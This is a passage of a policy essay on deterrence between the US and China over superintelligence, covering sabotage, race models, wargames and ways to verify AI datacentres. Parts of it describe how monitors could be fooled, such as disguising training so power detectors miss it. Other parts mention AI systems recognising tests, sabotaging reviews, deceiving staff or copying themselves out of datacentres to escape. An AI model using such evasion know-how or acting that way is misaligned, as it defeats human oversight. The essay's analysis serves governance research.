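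Delaney judges a slowdown and an American race roughly by the chance that researchers make AI safe and by how good the resulting balance of power would be. A slowdown gives researchers more time but leaves the two countries sharing power, while the race leads to American dominance. He gives no figures, but invented ones illustrate the comparison. Suppose the chance of making AI safe is 60 per cent with a slowdown and 40 per cent without, and an American thinks a shared future 80 per cent as good as a dominant one. The slowdown is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the race 0.4. If nuclear war is worth nothing, sabotage is the better choice only when its chance of causing one is below about 17 per cent. An American who thought the extra time would make no difference to safety would prefer the race even if sabotage carried no risk of war.

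### What past attacks achieved

Hendrycks and colleagues use Stuxnet as their example of covert sabotage. According to Abecassis, it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium. Estimates of the delay range from very little to about two years. Some of it may have come from confusion, since Iranian engineers did not know at first why the machines were failing. An AI developer might be similarly confused, but only until it learned the cause.

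In June 2025 the United States went much further and bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. In a preliminary assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the bombing had set Iran's nuclear programme back a few months. About a week later, a Pentagon spokesman said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. These estimates differed even though satellites had photographed the damage and inspectors had studied the sites for years. A government that had secretly damaged a rival's AI project would probably know even less about how much time it had gained, and it would need to know this to decide whether to attack again.

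By early March 2026 the United States and Israel were again at war with Iran, and Iran retaliated by striking datacentres. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that drones directly hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and that another drone landed close to an AWS facility in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to put out fires did further damage. In April a second group of Bahraini facilities went down, which took the whole region offline.

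On 15 September, six months after the first attacks, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three zones in the Emirates. It said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027. The drones did more lasting damage than many people might have expected, and the disruption at the damaged sites easily exceeded Delaney's six months.

The attack succeeded in disabling the buildings, but it interrupted customers' work for a much shorter time. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes the company's statement that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, so it could afford to replace what it had lost.

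The most advanced AI projects might be harder to move. A bank that needs a few hundred servers can rent them in another country, but few places have room for a project that fills a datacentre. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity for AI is. If he is right, a developer that lost its largest site might wait a long time for another, or have to push other customers out.

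Iran's strikes are weak evidence about whether China would attack datacentres in Virginia in peacetime, because Iran was already at war, had no nuclear weapons, and attacked datacentres outside the United States. But the strikes make it easier to imagine datacentres as military targets, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering putting datacentres underground. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to do that. A government that has just seen drones destroy its datacentres may find it hard to agree, even if it doesn't want to build superintelligence.

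### Models of the race

RAND has published mathematical models that examine whether governments would hold back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe two countries that each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. One of them is certain to reach AGI first and receives A. The other receives a smaller benefit, B. If either has accelerated, both pay a cost c, which covers misuse, war between great powers and AI that nobody controls. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of coming first, which is less than one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays if

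(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3, so the left-hand side is 16. If c is 10, the result is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country ends up with 50 when it could have had 60. If c is 30, neither wants to be the first to accelerate. But if one country expects the other to accelerate, it will accelerate too, because a disaster would harm it either way. In this model, fear of losing control can therefore make restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

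Neither country in the model can attack the other. One way to add sabotage is to assume it cancels part of the advantage of going faster. If it raised x from 0.3 to 0.45, the reward for accelerating would fall from 16 to 4, and even a loss of 10 would make restraint stable. Under this assumption, sabotage can change a government's choice without stopping a project, which answers part of Abecassis's objection. But the calculation leaves out the cost of the attacks and any retaliation, and two countries already racing would still have no reason to stop.

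Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that goes on for many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries earn ordinary profits from the AI they have. Each earns C if both are cautious, while a country that accelerates alone earns F. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, caution is stable when

C − F > [(1 − p) / p] × [(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c]

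With the first set of numbers, the last bracket is 6. Caution then has to give a country only about 0.7 more per round than racing would if the chance of AGI in each round is 10 per cent, but 6 more if the chance is 50 per cent. So restraint is hardest to sustain when AGI seems close, which is also when the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues most depends on it.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage directly in its models, which also have two players, the United States and China. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in the simplest version each country does best by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the contest less stable. Root finds conditions that could support cooperation only when he includes accumulating catastrophic risks,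 such as misuse or AI with the wrong goals.

Root's result supports the proposal's claim that countries would sabotage each other, but not that this would lead to restraint. In his basic model, both countries keep attacking and both grow more slowly. The danger of a shared catastrophe gives them a reason to stop, as it does in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue more optimistically in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In terms of the first RAND model, they could be right if c is large enough, but nobody has measured c, and governments would act on their own guesses about it. Abraham and colleagues list their assumption that both countries make the same guess as one of their model's limitations.

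### Games with people in them

Exercises with human players can include bluffing, anger and confusion, which the models leave out. In two tabletop games that Abecassis describes, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the players representing the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he acknowledges his sample is limited.

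The players' willingness to sabotage each other is some evidence for the forecast behind MAIM, but weaker evidence than real attacks would be, because a player who orders a cyberattack faces no serious consequences. The finding that sabotage never stopped a project is weaker still, because the organisers or the rules of a tabletop game decide how much damage an attack does. If they assume that a datacentre recovers in three months, no player can destroy one permanently, however many times the game is played.

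The small number of games is a further problem. If an attack had a one in four chance of halting AI development, ten games would still pass without a halt about 6 per cent of the time. RAND has run more games than most. Rich Girven reports that its team ran 52 two-hour exercises about AGI crises, but these covered nine scenarios, so each scenario had fewer than six runs on average, with about 13 people in each run. Predd and colleagues describe a format in which participants discuss a crisis with someone playing the US national security adviser. Such exercises can show what Americans might advise their president to do, but not whether Beijing would give in.

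League and Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, make a similar complaint about wargames in general. Most of the wargames they reviewed that claimed to be analytic had too few control runs for comparison and did not properly account for errors and biases. The players' backgrounds also affect the results in ways that are hard to measure. Players who already worry about superintelligence will probably treat a recursion as an emergency, while trade officials might spend the two hours discussing tariffs.

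Games can reveal misunderstandings that nobody planned for. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One game cannot show how often this would happen in a real crisis, but it raises a problem for the idea of using mild sabotage as a signal. If one side can mistake restraint for preparation to fight, it could also mistake a limited attack on a datacentre for the start of a war.

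## Whether rivals could observe and verify each other's projects

The American and Chinese teams in that crisis simulation misread moves that both could see. A government judging a rival's AI project has less evidence, because much of what matters happens inside computers. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that this is MAIM's critical weakness. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits.

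### What a rival could get wrong

Arnold worries about false alarms and missed advances. In his example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, wrongly concludes that China is surging ahead, and sabotages its projects. China retaliates. In his example of a missed advance, American spies overlook a powerful new model design, Washington does nothing, and China reaches superintelligence first. A government that fears missed advances more than false alarms will act on weaker evidence, which adds to the hair-trigger risk. If the spies had overlooked a recursion that was slipping out of control, their mistake would harm China too.

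He gives four reasons to expect such errors. One is that governments may track the wrong things. Chips, datacentres and computing power are the easiest to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning more from the same data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost far less than the leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. R1 shows that counting chips can mislead, but it brought DeepSeek close to the American leaders, not past them, and the Americans learned of it because DeepSeek published it. Rivals would find it harder to detect such a model if its developer kept it secret.

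A laboratory might make a breakthrough, and use it or lose control of it, before its rivals clearly understood what was happening. Arnold also expects the work to be spread over many places. At least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, some at several sites, and there are more in Europe.

He thinks China could observe its rival's projects more easily, since security at Western laboratories is lax, while Chinese companies work closely with a government that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions. The Americans can learn something from the many models that Chinese companies publish, but the two governments would probably still have unequal information. Beijing might know that no American recursion was under way while Washington had to guess about China, and fear on one side alone could start an exchange of sabotage.

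Arnold's remaining concern is the spying itself. An agent who finds out how close a rival is to superintelligence can also steal the methods for getting there, and the rival can't tell whether the agent came to check on progress or to steal. Each government also has a reason to plant false information that makes its projects look less advanced, to avoid sabotage. Once an agency finds one forged document, it has to doubt the genuine ones too, including those that show harmless work.

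### Using threats to get inspectors in

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals would struggle to see each other's progress in any race to superintelligence, which is a fair defence of MAIM against the charge that it creates the problem. But some responses to a race need much better information than others. A government needs to know a great deal about a foreign laboratory's work to choose the right moment for sabotage, whereas it can make its submarines harder to find without that knowledge.

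Arnold accepts Hendrycks and Khoja's point that spies already watch AI companies, and doubts only that the spies will see enough. Hendrycks and colleagues would add inspections, which they expect rivals to accept because of the threat of sabotage.

David Abecassis of MIRI calls this circular, because the threat depends on the monitoring it is supposed to obtain. A state could avoid this problem by threatening to act if a rival refuses to admit inspectors, since it can already observe a refusal. Satellites can find a large datacentre, and a state doesn't need spies to learn that the owner has turned inspectors away. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can itself count as a sign of a violation.

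Refusing an inspection is weaker evidence of a dangerous project when harmless projects often refuse too. Suppose a government thinks that one large datacentre in 20 is running a recursion. Suppose also that owners of dangerous projects refuse inspection 90 per cent of the time, and owners of harmless ones refuse 60 per cent of the time because they fear losing trade secrets. A refusal then raises the chance that a site is dangerous from 5 per cent to only about 7 per cent. If inspectors could check a site without learning its secrets, so that only 5 per cent of harmless owners refused, a refusal would raise it to about 49 per cent.

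The circularity charge is therefore strongest when inspection means handing secrets to a rival, and weaker if an innocent owner would accept some kind of inspection. Even then, the threat would have to be believable, and the owner would know that a government might hesitate to attack a building on a 49 per cent chance. Abecassis adds that a state would have to examine anything it learned through coercion very carefully, since an owner who opened one site under threat might have moved the work to another.

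### Finding the chips

Inspectors need to know where datacentres are. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how large a datacentre can be without outsiders noticing it. They measure size in H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips.

Satellite imagery is a good first filter because states can collect it without a rival's permission. It shows that a building exists and roughly how much power it could use, but not what its computers are doing. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has to remove the same amount of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of around 2,000 square metres. An automated classifier found every datacentre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images, but missed all four below that. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets,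 and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

Electricity records can confirm that a site draws steady power, but so do smelters and cryptocurrency mines, and a rival government would have to hand the records over. Another approach is to count chips as they leave the factory, which is feasible because so few companies make the most advanced ones. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million. Those chips are probably scattered among many owners, but their number sets a rough upper limit on the size of the largest secret cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

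Location checks help to keep track of chips after their sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checks based on delay, which manufacturers could add through a software update. A server at a known place sends a chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time t before the reply arrives limits how far away the chip can be:

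distance ≤ speed of light × t / 2

A reply after four milliseconds means the chip is within 600 kilometres. A dishonest owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting the key.

Location checks on advanced chips are close to ready. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, which would require them on exported chips. But the checks are better suited to catching smugglers than to monitoring a rival. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust American software reporting on chips in Virginia, and a chip designed in China would not respond to an American server unless Beijing had agreed to it.

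### Checking what the chips are doing

Once both sides know where a datacentre is, a power meter can help show whether its chips are training a model. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate at once, which takes a lot of power, then exchange results, which takes less. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls with it. Running a finished model for customers, called inference, doesn't produce this regular pattern because requests arrive at irregular times.

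Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used a technique from sonar to build a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations it caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. They then tried eight ways of hiding the training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the detector, hiding the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, training disguised this way needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing power to reach the same result. At that rate, a three-month run would take about six to eleven months on the same chips.

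A meter can sit outside the building, where the owner can't tamper with it. But Kimpson and colleagues have not tested theirs on a real datacentre, and other computing work with a similar rhythm also sets it off. The day-long test gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time, so a government that ran it every day on 100 harmless datacentres would get about 37 false alarms a year. That rate would be tolerable if alarms led to visits by inspectors, but not if they led to sabotage.

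Data from the chips themselves could also reveal training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses measurements that chips already record, such as power use, to distinguish training from other work. Its tests include 59 disguised training jobs. Kimpson and colleagues cite an accuracy of 98.2 per cent for this kind of method, falling to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised jobs. Such methods also become less accurate when a developer spreads its training across several providers of computing power, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). More ambitious designs would have each chip keep a signed log of the software it ran. Baker and colleagues think such logs could eventually show more than any other method, but a government would first have to trust that the manufacturer had not built in a way to falsify them.

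Separate devices could monitor the data that passes between chips, or between a datacentre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway, so far only a design, that would record traffic on the outside connection for later checking. The gateway could also help catch an AI copying itself to computers outside the datacentre, since the copy would have to pass through it.

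### Inspectors, human and artificial

Human inspectors could start work before most of this equipment is ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, rates joint monitoring of a datacentre's fences and entrances as highly feasible within two years. American and Soviet inspectors did something similar at missile factories. Guards from both sides could make sure that nobody secretly moved chips in or out, and tamper-evident cameras could watch the chips themselves. This would show which chips are in the building, but inspectors would need other checks to learn what they are being used for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would require owners to turn off their chips if inspectors can't establish that the chips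 are doing only permitted work.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI inspectors that would report only a verdict. Two governments might agree on which AI to use and what question to ask it, then run the AI inside the datacentre on a computer that both had checked. The AI could read the laboratory's code and records, answer "compliant" or "not compliant", and erase everything else. Because an inspection would reveal very little else about the owner's work, refusing one would look suspicious.

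Arnold objects that the scheme should not rely on tools that don't exist yet. Since he wrote, companies have begun to use AI routinely to review code for bugs, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks some of these tools could be adapted to look for forbidden research. But he says outsiders would have to be sure that the review covers all the relevant code every time, and that the AI doing it is competent, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the process. The last condition is a problem when the review is meant to detect whether somebody has lost control of an AI, because a reviewing AI built from a similar model might have the same faults.

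Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest joint off-switches, which would let rivals stop a project without bombing it. A switch could send chips a command to stop, or the chips could need a new permit every few weeks and stop if none arrived. The permit system is harder to evade, because an owner who blocked messages would also block the permits. An off-switch provides no information about what a project is doing, so governments would still need other evidence before using it. They would also have to decide who could use it. If the United States and China both had to agree, the one running the dangerous project could refuse. If either could act alone, it could shut down the other's harmless services during a trade dispute. Baker and colleagues advise caution with devices that both check compliance and enforce it, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each use.

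Researchers who examined six kinds of verification found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified. But they expect a determined state to get around verification devices on and near AI chips until the research advances substantially. Interviews, whistleblowers and spies need less preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work.

### Power and control need different checks

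A government that fears domination needs to know how much computing power its rival has and how far ahead the rival's AI is, while one that fears a loss of control needs to know whether people still direct the research and whether the safeguards work. Two laboratories with the same number of chips, the same electricity use and equally capable models could differ completely in how much control people have over the research and how well the safeguards work.

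Most of the methods that are nearly ready help with the first task, and they could miss a recursion. The AIs doing the research would spend much of their time reading, reasoning and writing code, all of which is inference. Their power use would look like that of a chatbot serving customers, at least until they trained a large successor. Their early experiments could be tiny. Scher cites research on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the new methods in these models took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. Finding out which ideas work at full scale still requires larger experiments, which are easier to detect.

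| Method | What it reveals about a rival's strength | What it reveals about control |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity records | Size of large sites | Nothing |
| Location checks | Where known chips are | Nothing |
| Power meters | Whether chips are probably training a model | Very little |
| Logs kept by chips | Which models ran, and for how long | Whether unapproved models ran |
| Tests of finished models | The gap in ability | Some warning signs, but no proof of safety |
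| Review of code and model outputs | New research methods | How much of the research AIs are doing |
| Resident auditors and whistleblowers | Plans and rough progress | Who makes decisions, and whether staff heed warnings |

Scher's catalogue of 28 methods is the most useful guide to the second task. He wrote it with a ban on some AI research in mind, but several of the methods would also show who was directing the work. One is to have software scan what people ask a company's models to do and what the models write, and flag any AI research. Inspectors could then compare the amount of research with the time people had to check it. Suppose a laboratory has 500 researchers, who can each carefully review 40 pages a day, and its AIs produce two million pages of code and notes a day. The researchers could check at most 1 per cent of it. Such a low share would be a serious warning even if the two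 governments had never agreed on what "fully autonomous" meant.

An auditor who works on site at an AI laboratory could learn things that logs don't record, such as whether managers stopped a project after a bad test or found reasons to continue. The American nuclear regulator has had a similar arrangement since 1978, with full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country.

Whistleblowers could also expose a secret project, and governments could encourage them with money, anonymity or asylum for their families. But a recursion, in which AI takes over the work of AI research, would leave fewer people to speak up. If each insider has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, a project with 500 staff has a 99 per cent chance of exposure, while one that has replaced all but 20 of them with AI has an 18 per cent chance. Interviews would also be less useful, because the few people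 left may not understand the work well enough to describe it.

Establishing whether the safeguards work is harder still. Inspectors could confirm that a laboratory's model had passed an agreed test. But Baker and colleagues point out that somebody would have to show that passing the test made the model safe, and Scher notes that models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. An inspection can't prove that the safeguards work if the laboratory itself has no proof.

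A laboratory racing for dominance wants to hide its strength, but it may cooperate more on checking whether it is about to lose control of its AI. It wants to know this itself, and foreign experts might spot something its own staff had missed. But their findings could also give a rival grounds for sabotage, so a laboratory would be more willing to show its safety records if a bad result led first to a pause and a repair.

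These checks would do little to find an AI that had already escaped. An expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said that a highly capable system needs at least eight to sixteen chips, or 72 and more for some designs. That is far too few for a satellite to notice. Investigators would have to look for unusual network traffic and use of software tools, but an engineer who had worked on automatic detection on servers and browsers told the interviewers, "we never really succeeded at that".

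### Security against visibility

Many of the measures that protect a model from thieves also hide it from rivals. If a laboratory encrypts its records, vets its staff and seals off its network, a foreign government can no longer tell whether the laboratory has started a recursion. For this reason, Hendrycks would leave American companies open to Chinese spies, but spies who can observe the models can also steal them.

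Verification could solve this problem if it confirmed facts about a project without revealing the project's secrets. A rival needs to know that people are still in charge but does not need the model weights. Baker and colleagues favour methods that keep models, data and code confidential, and the AI inspector that gives a one-word answer is an extreme example. Kreps and colleagues consider traditional arms control poorly suited to artificial general intelligence and suggest an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. If states managed that, they could open their civilian datacentres to inspection without exposing military ones, but they would need another way to check the military work, which is probably what rivals fear most.

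AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until that year, takes the opposite approach. According to a reader's *Executive summary*, the United States and China first declare their computing power and pause all new training. When training resumes, every leading company must publish its algorithms and give outsiders access to its models. Spies have little left to steal, and rivals can see how each new system works. But publication would help anyone with a hidden datacentre. Scher recommends keeping the best algorithms secret so that hidden projects fall behind.

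Companies already know how to improve their security considerably, but the devices that would let a rival check a sealed laboratory are mostly unfinished. If laboratories shut out spies before those devices are ready, rivals could go several years without being able to spy on each other or inspect each other reliably, perhaps while AI was taking over the research. Resident auditors could fill some of that gap, since a laboratory can admit a few people it has vetted while keeping hackers out.

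### The Multi-Sovereign variant

A 2026 extension of the proposal, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, tries to solve the problem of observation by having an international body concentrate most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few monitored sites. The body would develop AI there and watch everything that passed between the systems and the outside world. Member states could use the resulting models for approved purposes. If a member broke the rules, the body would restrict its access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power in general.

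Member states could also act without the international body. A minority of them, perhaps 30 per cent, could turn off the chips at any site. In an extreme case, a single state could attack a site, which would be far from any city. This part of the plan, called Multi-Sovereign MAIM, is meant to protect members if one government or the body itself tries to abuse its position. A large enough minority could also vote to pause development against the body's wishes.

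The low threshold means that any six of the 20 members could stop a project, so its owner could not veto the decision and no country could shut down the others' projects by itself. A low threshold also makes sense if countries fear losing control of an AI, because an unnecessary pause only delays work, whereas a country that is outvoted when the danger is real may not get another chance to stop it. With only a few sites, it would be easier to place auditors, read the AIs' work and compare the amount of work with the number of people supervising it.

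But concentrating the chips creates its own dangers. The country that hosted the largest site could seize it, and an AI that deceived the staff there would have most of the world's advanced chips at its disposal. Members would still have to look for hidden datacentres, with the same satellites and the same blind spot below 10 megawatts. They would also need to trust the switch, and if one member supplied its software, the others might wonder whether it would work against that member.

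The model for the new body is the European Coal and Steel Community, which began operating in 1952, about two years after the French government proposed it. The precedent is encouraging because its members had recently been at war, but by then France and West Germany had a common adversary and neither was trying to dominate the other. The United States and China would be giving up their lead over all other countries, and perhaps also the hope of getting ahead of each other.

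The United States and China have so far agreed to much less. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", its name for AI of every kind, while the Chinese version says "AI". The two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but the quoted terms do not mention inspections. A government that had lost control of an AI could use the channel to warn the other and ask for help, but without inspectors the other government would have to decide whether to believe the warning.
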